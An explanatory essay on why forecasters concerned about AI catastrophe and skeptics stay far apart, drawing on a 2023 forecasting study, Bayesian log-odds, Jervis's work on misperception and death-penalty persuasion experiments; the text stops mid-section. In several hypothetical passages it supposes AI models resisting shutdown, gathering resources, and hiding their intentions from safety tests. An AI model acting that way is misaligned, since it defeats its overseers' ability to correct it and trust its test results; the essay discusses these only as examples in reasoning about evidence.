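# How concerned and skeptical forecasters read the same evidence about AI

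## Two groups, one body of evidence

Since 2022, researchers have asked artificial intelligence (AI) specialists and experienced forecasters to estimate the probability that AI will destroy humanity this century. In one study, estimates ranged from one in a billion to 65%. A common explanation for such disagreement is that some people have not read the relevant evidence or talked at length with a serious person from the other side. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, tested this explanation by bringing two opposed groups together for eight weeks.

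*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-month discussion between eleven people "concerned" about AI and eleven "skeptics". At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10%. After the two groups had read the same material and debated it, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. By then each side could state the other's best arguments roughly as the other would have, so misunderstanding probably explains little of the remaining disagreement. Outside events were partly responsible for the small change in forecasts. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave as their reason the response of governments and the public to AI risk after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

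In these forecasts, "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stays below one million. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

The concerned and skeptical forecasters had time, goodwill and much the same evidence, but they stayed very far apart. One or both groups may have reasoned badly, or both may have reasoned well from different starting points. Deciding between these explanations requires looking carefully at who the forecasters were and how evidence turns into a forecast.

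### Superforecasters, experts and two misleading labels

Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-run forecasts. In the competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite for that record, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and most research on this kind of judgment covers geopolitical events up to two years ahead. A forecast made in 2023 about 2100 is for 77 years ahead. Some evidence suggests that experts still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on certain slow-moving questions, though they are much less accurate than over two years. Nobody knows how fast the skill fades beyond 25 years.

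A domain expert is someone who works on the subject, but researchers in this field use the term loosely. The experts in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. The concerned group of 2023 consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study. Two of the skeptics were domain experts, and several of the concerned participants had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the groups did not divide cleanly into forecasters and experts.

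The researchers chose two groups whose views were far apart. Skeptics had to have forecast less than a 1% chance of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament, while the concerned group was made up of people the researchers expected to forecast more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Most experts are not that worried. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a summary from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the 2022 forecasts of extinction by 2100 as 3% for domain experts in AI and 0.38% for superforecasters. Recruitment therefore explains much of the initial gap between the groups, but much less of why it persisted.

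"Skeptic" and "concerned" are the researchers' labels, and readers can easily read too much into them. The skeptics did not think the danger was negligible. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. They also expected AI to become powerful. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, compared with 88% in the concerned group. The concerned group did not regard catastrophe as the likely outcome, since a forecast of 25% leaves a 75% chance that it won't happen.

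Someone can also share most of the concerned group's worries and still give extinction a low probability. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a comment on the forum summary by Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues (2024), *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, where he estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

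### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% equals odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% equals odds of 1 to 999.

The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, connects the two. In the odds form, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) is a standard reference, it reads:

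new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the rule with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4. A positive result therefore raises the probability of sickness from 20% to about 43%, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy.

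If both groups in the 2023 study accepted that a finding about AI had a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of catastrophe, the median concerned participant would go from odds of 1 to 3 to even odds, or from 25% to 50%. The median skeptic would go from odds of 1 to 999 to odds of 3 to 999, or from 0.1% to about 0.3%. Both would have given the finding the same weight, but an onlooker might think the skeptic had ignored it, because one forecast rose by 25 percentage points and the other by only about 0.2. As the Stanford entry notes, people with different priors can agree completely about how strongly a hypothesis predicts the data.

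Percentage points hide this because they squeeze together everything near zero. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page on a website of mathematical explanations, makes the comparison vivid: the step from one in a hundred to one in a million is about as long, in percentage points, as the step from 11% to 10%. The remedy is to take the logarithm of the odds. On this log-odds scale, evidence adds instead of multiplying. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves anyone up by exactly one bit, whatever they believed beforehand. Converted to this scale, the medians of the 2023 study look like this:

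| Median forecast | Probability | Odds | Log-odds (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, start | 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.58 |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 1 to 4 | −2.00 |
| Skeptic, start | 0.10% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 |
| Skeptic, end | 0.12% | 1 to 832 | −9.70 |

The starting gap is 24.9 percentage points, or a factor of 333 in odds (about 8.4 bits). Raising the median skeptic to 25% would take evidence 333 times more probable in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that is not. That is equivalent to more than five independent positive results from Yudkowsky's test. By the end, the gap had shrunk by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds, from 8.4 to 7.7 bits. The scale also changes how far each group seems to have moved. The concerned group's drop of 5 percentage points is 250 times larger than the skeptics' rise of 0.02, but the changes in odds are similar, with the concerned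 group's falling by a factor of 1.33 and the skeptics' rising by a factor of 1.2.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs the plain probability, because the expected loss is proportional to it, while someone asking how much evidence separates two people needs the odds. On the log-odds scale, the groups look less like two blocks. The skeptics' initial forecasts ranged from one in a billion to 3%, a spread of about 25 bits, which is three times the distance between the two groups' medians. The highest skeptical forecast was less than half a bit from the lowest concerned one, 4%. The one-in-a-billion figure may mean little more than "practically never", so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

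A low prior also limits how far a person can expect to move. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If they expected their forecast to rise on average, they should already have raised it. Suppose someone at 0.1% sees a 10% chance of learning something that will raise them to 1%. That possibility alone contributes 0.1% to the average, so every other outcome would have to take them to zero. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a skeptic at 0.1% therefore cannot consistently forecast more than a 10% chance of rising above 1%. Skeptics who say they expect no big change of mind aren't necessarily being stubborn, since anyone with their prior would have to say the same.

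### Signal and noise

People often do not know which items count as evidence, though the discussion so far assumes that they do. Signal is evidence that bears on the question, and noise is the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, did much to popularize these terms in the study of warning and surprise with her 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) credits her with the theory that the Japanese attack surprised the United States because Americans did not see the signals amid the noise.

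Under Bayes' rule, a purely irrelevant item has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nobody's beliefs, but nobody can read the ratio off the item itself. In a passage reproduced on a University of North Carolina course page, Wohlstetter wrote that "after the event, of course, signal is always crystal clear", and that beforehand it is obscure and open to conflicting meanings. Historians of Pearl Harbor could look back from the event, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have to sort signal from noise without one. If the skeptics are right, there will be no disaster to show which warnings mattered, and if there is a disaster, the lesson will come too late to use. Meanwhile, people sort the evidence by what they already expect, a habit that the political scientist Robert Jervis began to examine in the 1960s.

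### Different evidence, different weights, opposite readings

Part of the disagreement over AI risk has little to do with evidence. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD about the AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Test results and incidents can bear on the factual and causal premises, but they cannot settle what should count as a catastrophe or how much risk is acceptable.

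Definitions account for a measurable part of the gap in the 2023 study. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median skeptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. Their odds differed by a factor of about 47, compared with 333 for existential catastrophe at the start of the study. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI was therefore about whether anyone would survive in remote places. The larger part of the gap remained, and there people can differ over the evidence in three ways.

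Two people may disagree because they have different evidence. If one has seen an experiment that the other has not, they can resolve the disagreement by sharing it. Robert Aumann proved that if two ideally rational people have identical priors, and their conclusions are common knowledge between them, those conclusions must be the same. The theorem doesn't prove that the two groups were irrational, because it requires identical priors, an assumption that *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls problematic in practice. The skeptics and the concerned forecasters had different priors. According to 80,000 Hours, skeptics tend to see change as gradual and the world as resilient, while concerned experts expect more abrupt shifts.

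The two groups may give **the same evidence different weights**. For example, both might accept that an item points towards danger, but one assigns it a likelihood ratio of 10 and the other 1.1. The clearest case in the 2023 study is theoretical arguments with many steps, such as the argument that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on these arguments. The skeptics distrusted long chains of logic about the future and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more. Reasonable people can disagree about how reliable this kind of argument is, and rereading the argument does not settle the question.

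Or they may read **the same evidence in opposite directions**, so that the likelihood ratio is above 1 for one person and below 1 for the other. An auxiliary belief usually makes this possible. This is a side assumption that determines what the evidence means for the main claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor, who can't draw any conclusion about a diagnosis from a white cell count without assumptions about how each disorder affects white cells. Suppose a company's safety test catches an AI model trying to avoid shutdown. Someone who believes such tests catch only a small part of what goes wrong will become more worried, while someone who believes they catch nearly everything, and that engineers fix what they catch, may become less worried. In a milder real example, three concerned participants lowered their forecasts in the months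 after GPT-4. The release of a stronger model might have been expected to alarm them, but they changed their numbers because of an assumption about how seriously society would respond.

In practice, people's priors affect how they weigh new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues consider the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?" and imagine that the answer turns out to be yes. A participant who already thinks AI is dangerous is likely to picture a system resisting a powerful government, while one who thinks the danger is remote will expect a harmless incident that meets the wording of the question on a technicality. They therefore assign different likelihood ratios to the same "yes", based partly on their priors. Bayes' rule treats prior belief and the strength of the evidence as separate, but here they are not, which makes it much harder to tell whether someone is drawing a sensible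 inference from background knowledge or distorting the evidence to fit their beliefs.

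## Jervis on expectations and evidence, 1968 to 2010

Robert Jervis was an American political scientist who studied how governments judge each other's intentions. His subject resembles the dispute over AI risk in that experts who had read much the same material drew opposite conclusions from it. In the 1960s some scholars believed that the Soviet Union armed itself out of fear, so that Western threats only fed a spiral of suspicion. Others believed that threats were needed to restrain it. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, argued that the two camps disagreed because they had different beliefs about what the Soviets wanted, not because they differed in morality or methods of analysis, as some commentators thought. Someone who thinks a country is frightened and someone who thinks it is ambitious will interpret the same new missile base differently, even if both reason clearly.

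### Seeing what one expects

The first of the article's fourteen hypotheses is that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold, which do much to determine what they notice. Under Hypothesis 1a, this effect is stronger when the data are ambiguous and when people are confident in the theory.

Part of the evidence came from a psychology experiment that Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman published in 1949. They tested people with playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour for their suit, such as red spades and black diamonds. People needed a longer look to recognise these cards than normal ones, and at first sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Once they correctly identified one wrong-coloured card, they spotted others much faster. Bruner and Postman also found that after very little confirmation, a guess tended to become almost impossible to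 change.

Nobody in the experiment had a reason to want spades to be black. Jervis suspected that much of what people call wishful thinking is the effect of expectations. American officials would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they read ambiguous evidence as showing the opposite because that was what they expected. People on either side of the AI debate who accuse their opponents of denial, or of a taste for doom, are claiming that desires shape their opponents' views. Different expectations could produce the same disagreement even if desires played no part.

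Jervis's Hypothesis 2 is that scholars and decision-makers err more often by being too closed to new information than by being too willing to change their theories. He based this on his reading of many cases and on experiments like Bruner and Postman's. He did not count how often each kind of error occurs, so the hypothesis is best taken as an informed judgment.

Hypothesis 3 is that people absorb contrary information into an existing view more easily when it arrives bit by bit, because they can dismiss each small conflict or add a minor exception. When it arrives all at once, the contradiction is harder to miss.

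Under Bayes' rule, evidence should have the same effect whether it arrives in one afternoon or over ten years. Suppose ten independent findings about AI are each 1.5 times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Together they have a likelihood ratio of about 58, which would raise a skeptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 5.5%. But a skeptic who meets them one at a time, and decides each time that a ratio of 1.5 is too small to bother with, will still be at 0.1% after the tenth. This error is easy to make because each decision looks sensible on its own. The calculation does depend on the findings being independent. Ten reports of the same weakness in the same model are closer to one finding than to ten, and a concerned reader who multiplies all their ratios together overcounts the evidence.

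In Hypothesis 4, Jervis expected misperception to be hardest to correct when people have no concept for what they are seeing, and easiest when they have the concept but think nobody fits it at present. Mid-nineteenth-century China had nothing in its experience that matched the Western powers, so its image of them was badly wrong and it learned slowly. Communist and Western leaders fell in between, since each knew how the other side described its own system but did not believe the description matched anything real. British and French statesmen of the 1930s knew from Napoleon that rulers with unlimited ambitions could exist, but did not think Hitler was one. Jervis added that people who lack the concept may sometimes learn faster, because they blunder so badly that they realise something is wrong.

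Most of the skeptics in the 2023 study seem closest to the statesmen of the 1930s in this respect, though the similarity is not evidence that they are right or wrong. They could state the other side's case well, so they have the concept of a dangerous AI, but they doubt that real systems will fit it. If Hypothesis 4 is right and the skeptics are mistaken, their mistake is the easiest kind to correct.

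### Signals depend on the theory

In Roberta Wohlstetter's account of Pearl Harbor, noise hid the signals of the coming attack. Jervis adds that people need some theory to identify a fact as relevant, so an item that is a signal for one person is noise for another. One of his examples comes from Wohlstetter's research. On 27 November 1941, Washington told General Short, the army commander at Pearl Harbor, to expect "hostile action" at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short thought it meant sabotage, the danger he was already worried about.

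In another example, from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, several ships with unusually large hatches were riding high in the water on their way to Cuba. Their cargo therefore had to be bulky but light, and strategic missiles were almost the only thing that matched that description. Jervis thought only someone trying to show that the Soviets would take great risks was likely to notice this.

### Why Jervis does not call this irrational

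Jervis warned against reading these hypotheses as a catalogue of mental failings. By "irrational" he meant acting under pressures that people would disown if they were aware of them. Fitting a new fact into a well-supported theory isn't irrational in this sense, since most people would happily admit to doing it. The psychologist Charles Osgood had noted that people in the West began to distrust men and proposals that the Soviets praised, and he took this as a sign of emotional rather than logical thinking. Jervis replied that anyone who believes the Soviets are aggressive has good reason to be suspicious of what they praise.

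Jervis's best illustration is an observer with one eye. A golf ball close by, a baseball further away and a basketball further still can all produce the same image on the retina. Without other clues the observer can't tell which ball is there, and nobody would call a wrong guess a distortion. In Bayesian terms, the image has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of the balls, so the observer's answer depends entirely on what they expected beforehand. Jervis thought such cases were rare in vision but common in international politics, where accurate clues are mixed with noise and deliberate deception.

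Science needs some stubbornness too, and Jervis wrote that "too little rigidity can be as bad as too much". In 1795 the astronomer Lalande saw a star appear to change position, assumed he had made an error, and missed the chance to discover Neptune. But astronomers who dropped their theories at every odd reading would make no progress.

Jervis applied the same reasoning to Britain's appeasement of Hitler. He argued that Winston Churchill, like Neville Chamberlain, fitted each ambiguous piece of evidence into the theory he already had. Churchill did not examine each Nazi action with an open mind to see whether the supporters of appeasement could explain it better. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis thought their methods were basically the same. He qualified this in a footnote, saying that if fear of war affected how the appeasers saw Hitler, their view had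 a psychological element that their opponents' view lacked.

Professional experience doesn't settle who reasoned better either. Opponents of appeasement were more likely to have worked in foreign affairs, but that work may simply have made them quicker to see aggression. British Foreign Office officials had overestimated German aggressiveness before the First World War. In an experiment that Jervis cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, and nobody could say which group was more accurate. An AI safety researcher who spends every working day looking for ways that AI could go wrong may be in a similar position, as may a forecaster who has learned from years of scored questions that dramatic predictions usually fail.

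Jervis is suspicious when a person's beliefs all support the same conclusion without being logically linked. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a military base from Finland. Finns who thought that giving way would have grave consequences also thought that the Soviets would back down if Finland stood firm, while those who thought that concessions would do little harm expected the Soviets to fight. But how much a base matters to Finland is very weak evidence of whether the Soviets would go to war for it. Americans divided similarly over a ban on nuclear tests. Supporters tended to believe that fallout was very harmful, that more tests would bring little technical benefit and that a ban would make peace more likely, while opponents tended to disagree on all three points.

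Three unrelated yes-or-no questions have eight possible combinations of answers. If nearly everyone gives one of only two combinations, something other than the evidence on each question is probably connecting the answers. This doesn't show that any particular answer is wrong, and Jervis thought the Finns who favoured concessions were probably right on both points. The same check applies to opinions about AI. How likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much harm slowing its development would do are largely separate questions. Someone who thinks the danger is great and slowing down would do little harm, or that the danger is tiny and slowing down would be ruinous, should ask whether they reached the two answers separately.

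Jervis developed this distinction in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976; new edition 2017), which contrasts rational with irrational consistency. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes, he calls consistency rational when well-grounded beliefs about the world explain it, as when someone expects two of their friends to like each other. It is irrational when people want their beliefs to agree more than the facts justify. They may then persuade themselves that their preferred policy is best in every respect, and so avoid weighing one goal against another. A review on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the usual result as a policy that aims at too many objectives and achieves none.

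The book also gives an example of two countries drawing opposite lessons from the same event. After the failed landings at Gallipoli in 1915, the British concluded that attacks from the sea were unlikely to succeed. The Americans, who had not taken part, thought new doctrine and technology might solve the problems, and developed the tactics they later used against Japan.

### Five safeguards

The 1968 article ends its discussion of openness with advice. Jervis recommends five safeguards for decision-makers:

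1. They should know that existing theories heavily influence how they interpret new information. A conclusion that seems self-evident to them may seem baseless to someone with another theory, and events often give their view less independent support than they think.
2. They should check whether they hold beliefs that support one another without being logically linked.
3. They should make their assumptions and predictions as explicit as possible, and decide before events happen what evidence would count for and against their theories.
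4. They should try to stop people and organisations from tying their main task, career or identity to one theory. The US Forest Service came to see its special skill as preventing fires, and it then did worse at its original job of promoting the best use of land.
5. They should have devil's advocates around, who examine the data in order to support unpopular hypotheses. This probably works better if the advocates actually believe what they are arguing.

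Jervis admits that these measures use resources, increase internal conflict and would not eliminate misperception. The 2023 study of AI forecasts partly applied the fifth safeguard, because people on both sides argued for views they really held.

The third safeguard matters most for the AI dispute because it lets people find out that they are wrong. Someone who has written down what they expect knows what should surprise them. This is harder than it sounds, since people often overlook that evidence which fits their own theory may fit another one equally well (Hypothesis 14). Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940 is an example. The British and Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway, but they expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The first part of the route was the same for a breakout and for an invasion, so the sighting had a likelihood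 ratio of about 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind, but they took it as confirmation of a breakout. Jervis thought they should have been a bit less confident in their interpretation, though he did not consider it foolish.

Hitler's early demands were ambiguous in the same way. While he claimed only areas where ethnic Germans lived, he might have had unlimited ambitions or might only have wanted to unite all Germans. His takeover of Czechoslovakia fit only the first explanation, and it convinced the appeasers that someone had to stop him. For AI, it is therefore useful to ask where the two camps' expectations differ. If both expect more capable models, the arrival of one should change neither side's view. Forecasting researchers now look for these differences by identifying cruxes, which are questions that will be settled soon and whose answers would change a person's larger forecast.

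### Iran in 1978

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later asked Jervis to find out why its analysts had not seen that the Shah of Iran was in danger. *Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010) contains his declassified 1979 report and a study of the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons.

The analysts believed that if the protests became dangerous, the Shah would crush them with massive force. He did not, so they concluded that the protests were not dangerous. Jervis thought this inference was reasonable, since revolutions rarely succeed against security forces that are working and willing to act. But the analysts could discover their mistake only once the crisis had become very severe. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review in the Wall Street Journal, calls this reasoning circular and the missing crackdown a worthless metric.

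The analysts relied on an auxiliary belief that the Shah would use as much force as he needed. It was false for reasons they did not know. He had cancer, which he kept secret. He wanted his son to succeed him but knew his son could not run the repressive regime that a massacre would require. He was also more hesitant by nature than he appeared. In a Defense Media Network article, the political scientist James Wirtz instead stresses that the analysts underestimated how hard the Carter administration was pressing the Shah not to use force. Jervis found that the analysts had not noticed that this pressure conflicted with their expectations, though he doubted that American policy determined what the Shah did.

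The same kind of reasoning can mislead people about AI. Someone who believes that a company would always switch off a dangerous system will take the fact that a system is still running as evidence that it is safe, but that inference is weak if they are wrong about the company.

In the report, Jervis also compared the people who thought the Shah was in serious trouble with those who thought he would survive. They differed in their general view of Iran, which they had formed long before the protests. Those who considered the Shah a weak and poor ruler took the unrest seriously, and those who considered him strong did not. The pessimists were right this time, but Jervis suspected that many of them had wrongly predicted the Shah's fall before. He also doubted that more discussion would have taught either side much, because discussion rarely helps when disagreements have such deep roots. In the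 2023 study, the skeptics and the concerned forecasters likewise hardly changed their views after eight weeks of discussion.

### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded, in a formal joint estimate, that Iraq had active programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Jervis argued that the main reason for the error was that the conclusion was very plausible, whereas many critics blamed careless analysis or political pressure. Saddam Hussein had pursued such weapons before, had used chemical weapons successfully, had the money and scientists to start again, and had no other obvious reason to obstruct the inspectors.

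This plausibility affected how analysts interpreted individual reports. Some treated Iraq's use of front companies to buy equipment as a sign of forbidden programmes, although Iraq also bought legitimate goods through such companies. Jervis remarks that people would have drawn very different conclusions from similar reports about Canada, and would have been right to do so.

Expectations also help explain why some analysts were right. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected reports that Iraq was seriously trying to buy uranium from Niger. Jervis attributes this to the bureau's belief that Iraq would not risk a deal in which it was bound to be caught, not to its analysts reading the evidence more carefully than others. Terrorism specialists were more inclined than regional specialists to see links between Saddam and al-Qaeda.

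Using background knowledge in this way is legitimate, but analysts can easily count it twice. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has a weapons programme, or odds of 4 to 1. She then learns that Iraq has used a front company, which is equally likely whether or not there is a programme, so her odds should stay at 4 to 1. But because she already believes in the programme, the purchase looks to her like part of it, and she treats it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her odds rise to 12 to 1, or 92%, and after a second such report they reach 36 to 1, or 97%, even though neither report is evidence of a programme. Jervis calls this bootstrapping, and he thinks it made the agencies much too confident.

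The agencies also neglected the absence of evidence. Inspectors had searched for years without finding the suspected biological weapons plants, and a CIA memo cited this as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well. But a failed search is also evidence that the plants don't exist. If a search would find a real programme 60% of the time, finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, so an analyst who starts at odds of 4 to 1 (80%) that the programme exists should drop to 1.6 to 1 (about 62%). If someone treats every failed search as proof of good concealment, no search can count against their belief. Jervis observes that the analysts did not seem to realise they held such a belief.

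A concerned person in the AI dispute could make the same mistake. If they think a dangerous model would hide its intentions, they could treat every clean test result as a sign of successful deception. Deception is possible, as it was in Iraq, so a clean result may be only weak evidence of safety. But it is evidence of danger only if a dangerous model is more likely than a safe one to produce it.

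Jervis concludes that better analysis in the Iraq case would have made the agencies less certain but would not have reversed their judgment. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough for a civil suit but not for a criminal conviction. In his view, the analysts' central mistake was that they did not understand, and so did not tell their readers, that their judgment depended far more on general plausibility than on the specific reports.

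### Objections

This account makes it hard to say afterwards who reasoned badly. If Churchill and Chamberlain handled evidence in the same way, whether each turned out to be right doesn't show how well he reasoned. Almost any stubborn reading can then be defended as the natural result of a reasonable prior. Jervis acknowledges that his view makes blame hard to allocate, and he calls it "psychologically disturbing and politically unacceptable". The safeguards partly solve this problem, because they apply to the reasoning and not to the outcome. A reviewer can check whether someone stated in advance what would change their mind, whether they counted their prior twice and whether they considered what evidence was missing. The Iraq analysts did badly on these checks, even though Jervis thought their basic conclusion was the best available. Judging the reasoning is useful for forecasts of AI catastrophe,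 since the outcome may not arrive in time to settle who was right. But two people can pass all the checks and still disagree about the probability by a factor of hundreds.

The evidence for Hypothesis 2 is also weaker than it looks. Jervis concedes that studying only failures makes it impossible to test claims about their causes. Investigators rarely examine the many occasions when someone ignored a strange report, stuck with the usual theory and was right. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Jervis cites with approval, points out that ordinary assumptions are correct most of the time, so more imaginative analysts would get more of the normal cases wrong. In 1979 Jervis suggested that the CIA also study its successes and false alarms. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell whether people are too closed to new evidence or closed-minded errors just get more attention.

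Jervis doubts the common view that the Iraq failure happened because analysts told the Bush administration what it wanted to hear. He agrees that politicians distorted the intelligence in public, but notes that other countries' services came to much the same conclusion as the analysts. The Wall Street Journal review also cites his observation that the intelligence community reacted with surprise and even disbelief when no weapons turned up. Chance may also have contributed to the failure. Much of the case for biological weapons depended on one Iraqi source, known as Curveball, who invented his story, and much of the nuclear case depended on one CIA analyst's early view of some aluminium tubes. Jervis thinks the estimate would have been much less alarming without these two people.

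One CIA official is said to have dismissed the Iran report, arguing that an expert on misperception was bound to find misperception. Jervis said the official was not completely wrong, though he thought the remark itself showed people's tendency to see what they expect. Historical cases can't fully answer the complaint, because the people in them differed in their information, jobs and incentives as well as in their expectations. To isolate the effect of expectations, researchers have to give the same evidence to people who already disagree, as psychologists have done in the laboratory.

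## Experiments that gave opposed groups the same evidence

### Capital punishment, 1979

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence. Lord, Ross and Lepper predicted that people on both sides would accept welcome findings at face value, look hard for faults in unwelcome ones, and finish more convinced of their original views.

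Researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on capital punishment, 24 in favour and 24 against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that neither conclusion had the better method overall.

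For each study, the students first saw a card with only the result and rated how far it had changed their views, on a scale from −8 to 8. Then they read about the method, critics' objections and the replies to them. They judged how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, wrote a short essay explaining their judgments, and rated the change in their views again.

Supporters of the death penalty rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted and 3.2 points more convincing than the other. Opponents preferred the study that found no deterrence, by 1.8 and 2.2 points on the same measures. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, which means judging evidence as stronger when it agrees with what one already believes. At the end, supporters said they had moved an average of 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against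 it. Lord and his colleagues took this as evidence of belief polarization, in which two people move further apart after seeing the same evidence.

The two groups reported moving in opposite directions only in the second step. After the result card alone, both reported moving with the evidence. Opponents of the death penalty became 0.4 points more favourable to it when they read that it deters murder, and supporters became 0.7 points less favourable when they read that it doesn't. After seeing the details and criticisms, opponents reported moving 0.9 points against the death penalty because of the study that supported it, and supporters reported moving 0.7 points in favour because of the study that undermined it. The criticisms seem to have given each side a reason to dismiss the finding it disliked.

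Edwards and Smith examined how this happens in two experiments, reported in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996). People spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. Checking arguments for errors is sensible, but nearly every study has some weakness, so someone who checks only the unwelcome studies will conclude that only those are weak.

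Biased assimilation is one of the better-supported findings in this literature. *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (Gerber and Green, 1999) reviews decades of research and lists many examples. In one, by Jonathan Koehler, parapsychologists and their critics both gave lower ratings to studies of extrasensory perception that contradicted their views, so scientific training did not remove the effect. Another, by Ziva Kunda, suggests that desires matter as well as the expectations Jervis emphasised. Kunda selected coffee drinkers and non-drinkers with roughly the same opinion of coffee's health effects and gave them evidence that coffee harms women. The women who drank coffee were less convinced.

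In one experiment in the review, people's prior views on the death penalty strongly predicted their ratings of research, except among participants who expected the researchers to compare their judgments with those of a panel of experts. People may therefore judge evidence more evenly when they expect their judgments to be checked.

### Reported change and measured change

The 1979 study had weaker evidence for polarization than for biased assimilation. The researchers asked the students how much their opinions had changed, rather than measuring their opinions before and after the reading. People may be bad at judging such changes. A student who has just written an essay attacking a study may feel more strongly opposed without holding a different opinion.

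Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) tested this in four studies. They found substantial biased assimilation, and participants said their views on capital punishment had become more extreme. But this polarization disappeared when the researchers compared opinions measured before and after. They also had participants write essays about their views afterwards, and the essays showed very little of the reported polarization. Gerber and Green describe the same pattern in two experiments by Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto on stereotypes of homosexuals. Participants said their views had become more extreme, but direct measurements showed no polarization.

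Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, separated two changes that researchers had been counting together. A person may go from a moderate view to an extreme one, which Kuhn and Lao regard as polarization, or from no view to a moderate one, which is closer to making up one's mind. They found that polarization did occur after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently.

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), by the political scientists Guess and Coppock, is the most thorough re-examination. They repeated the 1979 procedure online with 118 people in 2014, and got nearly the same results when they used the same analysis. In the table, a positive number favours the death penalty or the study that found deterrence.

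| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rated quality of the two studies | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.24 | −2.81 |
| Difference in how convincing they were | +3.2 | −2.2 | +4.10 | −2.22 |
| Reported change in support for the death penalty | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.58 | −3.06 |
| Reported change in belief that it deters | +1.4 | −1.8 | +2.76 | −3.46 |

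The reported changes were nearly twice as large in 2014, which may be because participants answered with online sliders instead of pen and paper.

Guess and Coppock accept the original numbers but dispute what they mean. In 1979 every student read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group to show how either study affected people's views. The 2014 replication was part of a larger experiment that compared people who received different amounts of evidence for each side. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read two studies in favour of deterrence, two against, or other combinations, some including studies with no clear result. Both supporters and opponents moved in the direction of the evidence, whether the researchers used reported or measured change.

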